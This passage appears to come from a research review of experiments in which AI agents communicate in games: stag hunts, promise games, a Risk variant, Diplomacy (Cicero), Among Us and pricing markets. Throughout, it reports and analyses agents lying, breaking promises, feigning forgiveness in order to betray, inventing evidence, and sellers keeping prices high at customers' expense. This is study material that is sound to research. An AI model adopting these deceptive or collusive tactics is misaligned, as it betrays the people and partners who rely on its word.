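Madmoun and Lahlou also tried messages in a ten-round public goods game with punishment. Each player received 20 tokens per round and, after contributing, could spend one token to take three from another player. With a multiplier of 1.6, each contributed token returned only 0.4 tokens to its contributor. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184 to 128 tokens. They attribute the fall to agents who signalled cooperation becoming targets for exploitation and punishment.

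With a multiplier of 4, contributions rose from 55% to 100%. This version is not a social dilemma, because each contributed token returns exactly one token to its contributor. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, which played only this version, went from contributing nothing to contributing everything.

The payoff figures are hard to reconcile with the stated rules. If everyone contributes fully at a multiplier of 4, each player should earn 80 tokens per round, or 800 over ten rounds, but the reported average is 480, the total for six rounds. If the games with messages were shorter than those without, the fall from 184 to 128 might be due to the difference in length rather than to the messages.

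### A liar in the group

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, used the same stag hunt to test the effect of a lying agent. They ran 720 games of five rounds each, 20 per condition, with three line-ups drawn from six models. All the agents could send messages, so the study compares groups containing a liar with honest groups, not silent ones. With the original four models and no liar, all four agents hunted stag in 77% of rounds, and 89% of individual choices were stag. That is a little below the original result.

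In the main test, a script replaced one of the four agents. It always broadcast "stag" but always hunted hare, so the group could never succeed. The other three agents chose stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second, and they averaged 50% over the whole game.

The average combines models that behaved very differently. After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek hunted hare for the rest of every game. Qwen did so in only 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13. One Qwen agent that had earned nothing for four rounds reasoned that the repeated friendly words might be a sign of growing trust.

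The models that gave up earned 2.42 points per round, and those that kept trying earned 0.45. An agent that is fooled once and then hunts hare four times averages 2.4, so the first group did about as well as it could after trusting the liar once. El Mir and colleagues call the second group's loss an "alignment tax", but acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the behaviour comes from safety training, model size or something else.

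The scripted liar behaves more like an attacker than a self-interested agent, because it could have earned 3 points by hunting hare without lying. A second script always said "stag" but hunted hare only half the time. It earned 2.64 points per round and the others earned 2.37, a difference El Mir and colleagues describe as an 11% premium. But it would have earned more by always hunting hare, and groups without a liar averaged 8.0. These games show how models respond to deception that a self-interested agent would have no reason to attempt.

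Another test had no liar but limited which messages each agent could see. In a ring, agents saw only their two neighbours' words. In a star, one central agent saw every agent's word and the others saw only the central agent's word. The table shows how often all four hunted stag.

| | All words visible | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt describes who can see what | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Prompt does not mention visibility | 100% | 100% | 80% |

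Agents in the ring cooperated perfectly when nobody told them they were missing a message, so missing information cannot explain the collapse. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that agents start to worry about the intentions of players they cannot hear.

That is plausible, but the prompts differed in other ways. The version that described visibility also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other version left out the number of players and hid the past actions of agents who were out of view. Even where every word was visible, unanimous rounds rose from 77% in the ordinary game to 100% in the version that did not mention visibility. The printed prompts suggest that the main difference between those two was the missing number of players. A wording effect that large makes it hard to attribute the other results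 in the table to a single cause.

### Promises that the agent did not choose

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models would keep a public promise in six one-round games. The experimenters selected the announcements in advance. The prompt told the model what it and the others had announced, then asked for its real choice. The experimenters counted the most common of five answers in each scenario as the model's choice. On average, the models broke 56.6% of their promises.

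The scenarios covered every possible announcement equally. An agent that ignored its own announcement would therefore contradict it half the time with two options and five-sixths of the time with six. The table compares these rates with those of three of the models in groups of five.

| Share of promises broken | Agent that ignores its own promise | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
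| Diner's dilemma (a shared bill rewards expensive orders) | 50% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Volunteer's dilemma (someone must pay or all lose) | 50% | 50% | 60% | 10% |
| El Farol bar (fun only if under half attend) | 50% | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Public goods | 83% | 83% | 48% | 0% |
| Shared fishery (it collapses if the total catch is too high) | 83% | 83% | 57% | 38% |
| Weakest link (the lowest effort sets the reward) | 83% | 83% | 50% | 3% |

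GPT-5-mini matched the benchmark in every game. It seems to have chosen its actions as if it had made no promises, as cheap-talk theory predicts when promises aren't binding. The models' written reasoning also fits this. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the explanations for 20,428 broken promises, and most models' explanations usually showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. Qwen3-30B, by contrast, kept every promise in the public goods game, including promises to give tokens away.

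The models broke their promises in about 73% of the cases where doing so would benefit them without harming the group, but in only 38% of the cases where they would gain at the group's expense. This gap could indicate some restraint, or it could reflect differences between games, because the harmful opportunities came mostly from the public goods game and the diner's dilemma.

The study had no condition without promises, and only one model acted in each scenario. It measures whether a promise changes the behaviour of the agent that supposedly made it, but cannot show whether the promise would have persuaded anyone or whether a listener would have lost by believing it.

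### Lies planned in advance

In Shi, Zhang and colleagues' *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents made their own promises and played further rounds after keeping or breaking them. Five agents played the same six games for ten rounds, with 20 runs per condition. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action in turn, and then chose what to actually do. Afterwards it rated how much it trusted the others, and the next round's prompt included those ratings. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

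When all five agents used the same model, the share of announcements they broke varied widely between games. It ranged from 0% in the weakest-link game to 62% in the volunteer's dilemma for Claude, from 15% to 97% for GPT, and from 10% to 99% for Llama.

Agents that broke most of their announcements did not always play selfishly. In the diner's dilemma, everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but any single diner gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive dish. GPT and Llama agents both broke more than 96% of their announcements. GPT agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one and earned 2 each, while Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99.

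In the cases where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90% of these breaks already appeared in the private plan. GPT in the volunteer's dilemma was an exception, at 4.5%. The protocol made planned lies more likely to appear, because agents were asked separately what they intended to do and what they would say, then reminded of their plan before the final choice. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a written plan may also fail to reflect the process that produced the action.

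Repetition reduced lying in some games. In the public goods game, GPT and Claude broke nearly all their announcements in the first round but at most about 10% by the end. In the diner's dilemma, however, GPT broke more than 90% throughout, and in the volunteer's dilemma its rate rose from 10% to more than 30%.

Agents could also become honest without becoming cooperative. When GPT and Claude shared a table in the diner's dilemma, both ordered the expensive dish in every round. At first they usually announced the cheap one, but by the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive one. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, while everyone continued to earn 2.

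A single Llama agent did much worse among other models. When it announced first, it earned 0.82 per round with four GPT agents, which earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 with four Claude agents, which earned 2.62 each. If the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish, these payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time. It could have earned 2 per round by always ordering the expensive dish too. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

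Shi and colleagues infer that Llama treats announcements as commitments while the other models treat them as cheap talk. The all-Llama groups cast doubt on this, because agents in them ordered the cheap dish almost every time even though their partners kept announcing the expensive one. Llama may simply tend to order the cheap dish, which other models can exploit with or without messages. Games without announcements would help to separate the two explanations, but the main results do not include any. Without such games, we also cannot tell whether the other models' announcements count as manipulation, which requires that Llama would have done better without them.

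### Strategic content or extra text

Lorè and colleagues compared agents with and without communication in 19,200 ten-round games between pairs of small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In half of the games, each agent sent one sentence before every round. The prompts showed the payoffs for options A and B without giving the game's name or length. Each payoff table appeared in six settings, such as business or international relations, with 100 pairs for every combination of model, payoff table, setting and communication condition.

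The table gives the average payoff per agent per round, first without messages and then with them. In the game Harmony, A is the better choice whatever the partner does, and both players do best if both choose it.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.98 → 2.87 | 2.61 → 4.57 | 2.37 → 4.68 |
| Granite 3.3 | 2.17 → 2.63 | 2.40 → 4.22 | 2.45 → 4.18 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.58 → 2.72 | 4.40 → 4.55 | 4.59 → 4.66 |
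| Falcon 3 | 2.61 → 2.74 | 4.12 → 4.14 | 4.17 → 4.21 |

On average across the models, messages raised the share of rounds with mutual cooperation from 42% to 72% in the prisoner's dilemma, and the share in which both agents hunted stag from 56% to 83% in the stag hunt. The cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is consistent with equilibrium theory, because repeated play with no announced end can sustain it. The stag hunt also required little trust, because hunting stag has the higher expected payoff when the partner is more than one-third likely to do the same.

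The Harmony results suggest that much of the improvement has little to do with strategy. Harmony poses no dilemma and no coordination problem, yet messages nearly doubled Qwen's payoff. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched between A and B after every round, which lowered their payoffs in every game in the table. With messages, the rate of switching across all models and games fell from 63.8% to 18.9%. Gemma and Falcon, which switched much less without messages, gained little from them.

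To find out whether the content of a message mattered, the researchers replayed recorded games and changed only the text just before each decision. If an agent chooses A with probability p in one round and q in the next, its two choices differ with probability

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The next table shows how much each kind of text lowered this probability, in percentage points, compared with no text. The irrelevant text consisted of sentences such as "Grass is green."

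| Text before the decision | Qwen | Granite | Gemma | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 4.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 7.4 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 4.8 |
| Irrelevant text, labelled as the partner's message | −8.2 | −10.9 | −6.4 | −0.5 |

Irrelevant sentences steadied Falcon as much as a real message did, and Qwen was the only model that the real message clearly steadied more. But the same irrelevant sentences made every model less steady when the prompt attributed them to the partner, so the models did respond to what their partner appeared to be saying. The replay does not explain Granite's large overall improvement. Earlier messages stayed in the history, and their influence may have built up over several rounds.

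A second replay combined a friendly or selfish message with a partner that had just chosen A or B. Compared with the friendly message, the selfish one raised Gemma's probability of switching by 12 percentage points if the partner had chosen A and lowered it by 24 points if the partner had chosen B. In all four models, the effect of a message depended partly on the partner's recent behaviour, which would not happen if the models reacted the same way to any extra text.

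Lorè and colleagues also searched the internal activity of Qwen and Falcon for a component that differed between friendly and selfish messages. When they removed it during a prisoner's dilemma, Qwen's switching rate rose from 6% to 70%. They did not remove random components of the same size for comparison, so the effect may not be specific to the content of messages.

### The game or the model?

Communication helped most clearly in stag hunts, where the agents wanted the same outcome and only needed to expect each other to pursue it. The largest payoff gap in a mixed group was in the diner's dilemma, where one agent's restraint lowers everyone else's bill. A lone Llama agent earned at least 1.5 points per round less than its partners in that game, and the gap was wider when it announced last. The gaps between models were at most 0.45 in the public goods game and below 0.40 in the volunteer's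 dilemma, the El Farol game and the weakest-link game. How much one agent can gain from another's trust or generosity therefore depends heavily on the game.

Different models still behave differently in the same game. In the public goods game, Qwen3-30B kept all its promises, while GPT-5-mini kept only those that matched what it would have done anyway. In the stag hunt, Mixtral stopped choosing stag after one betrayal, while Qwen2.5-72B usually did not.

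These differences can change with group size. In El Mir and colleagues' four-player games, GPT-4o responded to betrayal by hunting hare permanently in all 27 cases, but in groups of five and six it did so in only 10 of 27. The mix of models can also matter, even without a liar. When Madmoun and Lahlou's groups played without communication, pairs from the same family cooperated about half the time, while four different models never did.

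These agents learn nothing between games, so they resemble the frozen partners in the gridworld experiments. A Qwen agent that keeps hunting stag after four betrayals will probably do the same in the next game. An agent trained against it could exploit this habit repeatedly. Two populations that both learned from their rewards might soon abandon the habit.

### Recognised games and prompted motives

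Many of these games are textbook examples, so the models' training data probably includes discussions of them. Madmoun and Lahlou name the stag hunt in their prompts and acknowledge that models may be matching patterns from that data instead of reasoning. A model trained on the standard discussion would also have learned that "stag" is the obvious thing to say. The behaviour of GPT-4o and o1-preview in the public goods game also suggests pattern matching. Without messages, they contributed nothing, which is the textbook answer for a social dilemma, although contributing would not have reduced their own payoffs in the version they played.

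Lorè and colleagues reduce this problem by hiding the games' names, and they still find large effects. A model might still recognise a game from its payoff table, although the constant alternation in Harmony suggests that Qwen and Granite were not following a textbook solution. A stricter test would change the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong, then check whether the messages and actions change accordingly.

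The other objection is that the agents in all these experiments were told to maximise their own score or outcome, so an agent that breaks an assigned promise may only be following instructions. The result is still relevant, since developers may give deployed agents similar goals. But the rate of 56.6% was measured under that instruction, and it might be very different if the models were also told to keep their word.

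The instruction does not fully determine how the agents behave either. Qwen and Llama were told to maximise their personal scores but kept hunting a stag they could not catch. The story around the game also affects behaviour. Messages reduced switching in 81 of Lorè and colleagues' 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and significantly increased it in five. All five used a social or team setting with the same payoffs as the others. Messages therefore reduce switching across most stories and models, but the size of the effect varies so much that a figure such as 96.7% applies only to the prompt and models that produced it.

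## Long games with alliances and hidden roles

Agents have more to talk about in board games that last for dozens of turns. An agent can privately ask one rival to join an attack on another, and both partners can gain while the third player loses. Messages can be useful even though only one player can win, because the proof that they are worthless between opponents applies only to two-player games. Agents can also compare a partner's words with its later moves and stop dealing with a liar. But a partner that has kept its word for many turns may find it easier to betray them.

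The effect of a communication channel is harder to measure in these games because each result depends on many moves as well as many messages. An agent that communicates and wins may have won because of its moves. To separate the effect of the messages from that of the moves, researchers have to run the same game with and without the channel, and only some have done so.

### A conquest game with private negotiations

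In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a simplified four-player version of the board game Risk. The map has a region in each corner and two chokepoints that control diagonal movement. Each player's secret objective is to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. There are only two such pairs, so each rival wants either the same two regions or the other two. Players see only the territories they hold or border.

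On its turn, a player places new troops and can then attack, open one private negotiation of up to eight messages, and place up to two extra troops on a rival's territory. A player can give these support troops immediately in exchange for a promise, but nothing enforces the agreements.

In one game, the Yellow agent hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted and formed alliances with both Blue and Green. It then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive it, renewed the alliance to get Blue's support, and betrayed Blue on turn 17 to win.

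The players were agents based on six language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. To test the value of negotiation, O'Neill and colleagues changed one agent at a time, kept its three opponents the same, and replayed the same 162 starting positions. They used GPT-5.2 to judge from the messages and the agents' private notes whether a negotiation involved deception.

| Change to one agent | Games won | Negotiations in which it deceived | Agreements it kept |
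|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| Cannot negotiate | 12.3% | – | – |
| Told to keep to one partner | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% |
| Told to make ambitious demands | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Told to seek support troops | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |

An agent that could not negotiate won 20 games instead of 36, which is good evidence that losing access to the channel hurts an agent. However, the other three could still exchange information and agree on whom to attack, so the experiment measures the disadvantage of being left out while the others communicate. One player in Hughes and colleagues' chip-exchange game was in a similar position when only the other two could sign contracts.

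O'Neill and colleagues' comparison does not show how the channel affects the game as a whole. Average win rate cannot measure this, because four players win 25% of the time on average whether all of them talk or none do, as long as every game has a winner. Games with four silent players could show whether talk makes games longer, favours certain starting positions or helps stronger models more than weaker ones. The comparison also does not show whether the muted agent did worse because it lacked information, lacked allies or faced rivals who conspired against it.

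The prompt to deceive raised the number of wins from 36 to 53, so deception can apparently help an agent win against partners that do not learn from one game to the next. But the agent that sought support won 50 games while deceiving hardly more often than the unmodified agent, so most of the improvement was possible without extra lying. The prompt to deceive also told the agent to convince others that actions benefiting it were in their interest too, which is advice about persuasion as much as about lying. If all four agents received the same advice, each would again win 25% of the time on average.

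O'Neill and colleagues also had 40 people play 82 games in total, each against three agents. The people won 41.5% of the games, while language-model agents that started from the same positions won 22.0%. The people gave less away in negotiations, making 0.06 promises of support troops per deal, compared with 0.38 for the agents.

People kept 65.4% of their agreements and the mixed group of agents kept 70.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7%, was clearly more reliable than people, so the paper's abstract is only partly right to describe people as significantly less reliable partners than the agents. Gemini also deceived its partners in 31.2% of negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the mixed group. An agent can keep its agreements and still deceive its partners by lying about its objective.

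### How Cicero chose its words

Much of the interest in such games goes back to Cicero, the Diplomacy program that Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Diplomacy players compete for supply centres, and a player's units can support another player's attack. Unlike Kramár and colleagues' agents, Cicero negotiated in English, mostly with people who did not know they were talking to a program.

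Cicero produced a message in five steps:

1. It predicted what every player would do, based on the board and the conversations so far.
2. A planning algorithm chose Cicero's own move. The algorithm relied on models trained through reinforcement learning in games against copies of itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human play.
3. Cicero formed an "intent" for the conversation, which consisted of its own planned move and a move for its partner. It considered only moves that would benefit the partner or that the partner seemed likely to make, and picked the one that was best for Cicero.
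4. A language model wrote a message to match the intent.
5. Filters discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the intent or would harm Cicero's position.

Cicero revised its plan after every message it sent or received, then played the latest version. A message could therefore match the plan when Cicero sent it but not by the end of the turn.

Cicero's language model learned from 40,408 human games that included conversations. The researchers labelled the messages in those games with intents using another model, which they had trained only on situations where players did not seem to be lying. Experts checked Cicero's messages in 126 situations, before any filtering, and found that 93% were consistent with its plan, compared with 83% without intents.

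Cicero used reinforcement learning to help choose its moves, but it learned to talk by imitating people. Its success is therefore only weak evidence about what self-interested agents would learn to say on their own.

### Negotiation or tactics?

Cicero played 40 games in an online league, scoring more than twice the human players' average and ranking in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. No version of Cicero that could not send messages took part, so these results do not show how much its negotiating contributed.

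*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 180 games between seven copies of Cicero. In each game, only three copies could send messages. These three exchanged either ordinary English, messages only about moves, or random messages from old human games.

The better of the two meaningful kinds of message gained a player about 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero's strength comes from tactics.

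This is the closest anyone has come to isolating the effect of Cicero's messages, but it compares meaningful messages with random ones, not with silence. Random messages might mislead a player that takes them seriously. The interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit. Copies of one program may also need little talk, because each can predict the others with the same models they use to choose their moves. Human players are harder to predict, so conversation might help Cicero more against them.

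Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games in which two to four people played and Cicero filled the remaining places. A copy of Cicero won 20 of these games. Cicero occupied 99 of the 168 places, so we would expect it to win about 14 games if all players were equally strong.

Cicero was less persuasive than its human opponents. The researchers recorded each player's planned moves before the players talked, and counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient adopted a move that was not in the original plan. People succeeded with 21.1% of their suggestions to other people, and Cicero with 10.9%. However, its opponents knew they might be facing a program and became quite good at identifying it, so they may have rejected some suggestions because they came from a program. Cicero might have been more persuasive in the league, where players had no such warning.

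Together, these results make it likely that tactics account for most of Cicero's success. They do not show how a silent Cicero would have ranked in the league, where people might have preferred allies who replied to their messages.

### How honest was Cicero?

The original paper described Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful". *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) disputes this with examples from Cicero's games. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero had planned the attack before it made the promise. In another case, Cicero explained a ten-minute technical failure by claiming to have been on the phone with its girlfriend.

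Examples like these prove that Cicero deceived people, but not how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to compare the moves that players promised with the moves they made. They detected broken commitments in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. But about half of these detections were false alarms, and the software could not detect the betrayal of a general alliance. The rates are therefore better for comparing players than for estimating how honest any of them were.

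The players, however, marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. But they were poor judges, and caught only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling each other. They themselves lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to people.

Cicero could deceive other players while breaking few commitments, partly because its design made only some of its messages honest. An intent contained Cicero's real plan for the current turn, but the moves for later turns came from a model that imitated people. Cicero's promises about later turns therefore did not have to match any plan.

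The filters could also make Cicero misleading even when it said nothing false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive despite its designers' efforts to avoid deception, partly because it filtered out messages that would have revealed hostile plans. This classification depends on what a system leads others to believe, regardless of what its designers wanted. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's value estimates to help detect deception in Diplomacy by flagging suspicious proposals.

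It is still unclear whether this counts as manipulation in the sense used here. England would probably have defended itself better without Cicero's promise. But over a whole game, a player might gain more from Cicero's honest proposals than it loses from one betrayal.

### Hiding a role without words

In hidden-role games, a small informed team hides among a larger group whose members do not know whom to trust. If the two sides have opposite interests, equilibrium theory suggests that public discussion should favour the larger group, because its members could always agree to ignore the discussion and the hidden team cannot stop them from sharing evidence.

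Aitchison and colleagues' agents in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* had no channel for messages. In the main version of the game, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and a neutral green soldier harvests trees. Only the red soldier can see which team the others belong to, so the rest have to judge from how other soldiers move and shoot.

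The researchers gave the red soldier a bonus for actions that would mislead an observer about its role:

bonus = −ln [ π(a | true role) / P(a) ]

Here π(a | true role) is the probability that a soldier with the true role would take action a, and P(a) is the average of this probability over all the roles that the observer considers possible. Suppose an observer thinks a soldier is equally likely to be red or blue. If a red soldier would take some action with probability 0.2 and a blue one with probability 0.6, the average is 0.4. Seeing the action halves the observer's belief that the soldier is red, from 0.5 to 0.25, so a red soldier who takes it earns a bonus of ln 2, or 0.69. If the two probabilities were swapped, the red soldier would lose 0.41.

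With the bonus, the average probability that blue soldiers assigned to other players' true roles fell from 0.71 to 0.62. A soldier that knew only how many players each team had would average 0.66. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the deceived soldiers did worse than if they had observed nothing, but the 0.08 margin of error is too wide to confirm this.

The deception only slightly improved red's average score, which rose from −8.7 to −7.2 on a scale from −10 to 10, and only towards the end of training. Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. The researchers suggest that deception was either less valuable here than they expected or too difficult to learn. The green soldier did learn to disguise its role without a bonus, possibly because red had begun to imitate it, and blue soldiers were attacking both.

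We cannot learn from this experiment what a message channel would add, and Aitchison and colleagues leave that question to future work. But the agents misled each other through their actions alone, so researchers should not attribute all the deception in a hidden-role game to its discussions.

### Training language models to discuss a murder

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) added discussion to a game of this kind. In its text version of Among Us, four crewmates do tasks in a grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When a player reports a body, each survivor speaks twice, and then they vote on whom to eject. The crew wins by ejecting the imposter or finishing its tasks.

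Rewarding a small language model only for winning and completing tasks gave it little indication of which messages had helped. Even a model that had already learned to identify imposters soon went back to voting almost at random. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two training signals.

The first trained crewmates to listen. Between messages, the game asked each crewmate whom it suspected, and training increased the probability it gave to the real imposter. The second rewarded speaking. If B is the sum of the living crewmates' probabilities for the real imposter, a speaker earned

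r = B after the message − B before the message

For example, if three crewmates' probabilities change from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the speaker receives a reward of 0.4. Imposters received the negative of this reward, in addition to their reward for winning.

With both signals, crews won about twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from the listening signal rather than the speaking reward. When imposters and crews then trained against each other repeatedly, the crews' win rate settled between 51% and 56%. Imposters learned to accuse others in return, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them.

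Crews could talk under every training method, so the doubled win rate doesn't measure how much discussion contributes. The listening signal also taught crewmates to draw conclusions from their own observations, which would help them vote well even in silence. The researchers could separate the two effects by making the trained crews vote without discussion, or by replacing their messages with random ones, as Lowe and colleagues did in a simpler game.

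The crewmates also lied, often inventing evidence against the real imposter, because the speaking reward depended on what listeners came to believe, not on whether the message was true. Such a lie is not manipulation in the sense used here, since it helps the crewmates who believe it. But inventing evidence would be dangerous if a crewmate suspected the wrong player.

In some early runs, all the crewmates learned to say nothing and voted out the only player who spoke. This won nearly every game against an imposter that had not learned to expect it. Silence worked like Robson's secret handshake and had the same weakness, since an imposter that also stayed silent would have been safe. Sarkar and colleagues prevented such conventions by freezing one crewmate's policy. Their agents learned to hold discussions partly because the training setup ruled out a simpler code.

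### Evasive answers in 1,100 games

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) studied untrained behaviour in another text version of Among Us. Copies of Llama 3.2 played 1,100 games in groups of four to eight, with one to three imposters. Another model, Gemini, sorted what they said into types of deception.

Most of the utterances classed as deceptive (91.2%) were equivocation, vague or noncommittal language that misleads without being strictly false. Outright falsehoods made up 2.2% and concealment 0.7%, and the rest were unclassified. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages plain lies but still allows evasion.

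Probably not all of this vagueness was deception. The researchers applied the categories to crewmates as well as imposters, and equivocation dominated in both roles. A crewmate that says it was near the storage room but didn't really see what happened may be telling the truth. Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 utterances, but both could have mistaken a small model's vague style for a strategy.

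No type of deception predicted which side would win, and neither did the number or length of discussions. Crews that ejected more players won more often. Equivocation also rose with the number of ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. It may also have risen because games with more meetings contain more vague answers and more votes.

According to the abstract, deception rarely improved win rates, but a correlation is weak evidence for that claim. Imposters are probably most evasive when they are already under suspicion and likely to lose, so evasion could improve their chances and still appear to make no difference across all games.

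Every group could talk, so these games also don't show whether discussion helped the crews. Running the same groups with votes but no discussion would test this. If the crews won less often in silence, discussion must have helped them despite the imposters' evasions. Testing how much the imposters gain from talking would be harder, because muting only the imposters would give them away. The experimenters would have to mute some crewmates at random as well.

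## Markets and deployed systems

Sellers that agree on a high price gain at the expense of customers, who take no part in the conversation. Learning agents can also arrive at high prices without exchanging messages, so we have to compare these sellers with sellers that cannot communicate to find out what a communication channel adds.

### Sellers that never talk

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learning sellers set prices repeatedly in a simulated market with no channel between them. (Emilio Calvano also co-wrote the 2026 study of biased senders.) In the two-seller version, each seller picks one of 15 prices per round and remembers both prices from the previous round. The product costs 1 to supply, and seller i's share of the customers is

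exp((2 − p_i)/0.25) / [ 1 + exp((2 − p_1)/0.25) + exp((2 − p_2)/0.25) ]

where p_1 and p_2 are the two prices. The 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Seller i earns (p_i − 1) times its share. The table shows our calculations from this formula for four pairs of prices.

| Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's profit | Rival's profit | Customers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (one-round Nash equilibrium) | 1.473 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 6% |
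| 1.775 (typical after learning) | 1.775 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 17% |
| 1.925 (highest joint profit) | 1.925 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 27% |
| 1.66 (undercutting) | 1.925 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 16% |

In a single round, this is a social dilemma. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of permanent retaliation, here by charging 1.473, makes undercutting unprofitable if the discount factor γ is above about 0.39. These learners used 0.95, so a high price is possible in equilibrium without communication.

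Calvano and colleagues found that the sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, including when they differed in cost or demand and when there were more than two sellers. To find out why, the researchers forced one trained seller to undercut for a single round. The rival cut its price too, and both prices then returned to their earlier levels. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a learned strategy of punishing a price cut for a limited time and then returning to cooperation.

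### Is it really punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the pattern with 1,024 pairs of sellers trained in almost the same way. When one seller was forced to cut its price, its rival also cut in 1,013 pairs. Prices returned to their old level or cycle in 98% of pairs, after about five rounds on average. The researchers then froze the policies to find out what the sellers had learned.

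They first forced a seller to raise its price instead of cutting it. The rival still cut its own price in 960 pairs, a reaction Epivent and Lambin had found earlier. A seller protecting a high price would have little reason to respond to an increase with a cut, although this response is possible in equilibrium. In 914 pairs, the frozen policies led back to the same price or cycle from every possible combination of prices. These sellers would have recovered from any disturbance, so their recovery after a price cut is weak evidence of forgiveness.

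The threat also failed to deter a seller that planned ahead. The single undercut used in the original test was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated that the best possible reply to each frozen partner raised profits by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one seller could have gained by changing its strategy. Calvano and colleagues had found mutual best replies along the path of play in about half of their runs, which suggests that learners come closer to equilibrium, but the two studies trained and measured somewhat differently.

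High prices also depended on sellers staying with the partners they had trained with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measure prices with an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the price with the highest joint profit. Sellers that had trained together scored 0.669 on average, but the score fell to 0.134 when each was paired with a seller from another training run. In the 2020 experiments, sellers given new partners recovered some of their lost profit, but only after tens of thousands more rounds of learning.

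Other work suggests that punishment is one of several ways learners can reach high prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learners keep charging a high price whatever their rival does, and other conditions under which they respond to a deviation by permanently returning to the competitive price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) discusses learners that remember too little to threaten a rival but still reach high prices if they explore too little. In an experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues, limiting each seller's memory to its own last price helped keep prices high when sellers changed partners. These sellers could not punish a rival because they did not know what it had charged.

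The result may also depend heavily on the algorithm. Asker and colleagues found that short-sighted sellers reached competitive prices if they also calculated what they would have earned at prices they did not try. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that Q-learners do not collude if they explore enough, and that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing software.

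These disputes are more about why prices are high than about whether high prices can arise without communication. If sellers with a communication channel charge more than the competitive price, they might have done so without the channel too. Communication might matter more between sellers that have not trained together. Q-learners take a long time to reach a new joint price with an unfamiliar partner, and a message could suggest one immediately.

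### Language-model sellers with and without messages

Language-model sellers can also keep prices high without talking to each other, as in a 2024 study by Fish and colleagues where they charged 30–40% more than the competitive price.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compares markets with and without communication between sellers. Five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. Sellers posted asking prices, buyers posted bids, and the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. If a bid was at least as high as the matching ask, the lot sold at the price halfway between them. In one condition, each seller could also send a message to all the other sellers every round. The buyers could not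 read these messages and had no channel of their own.

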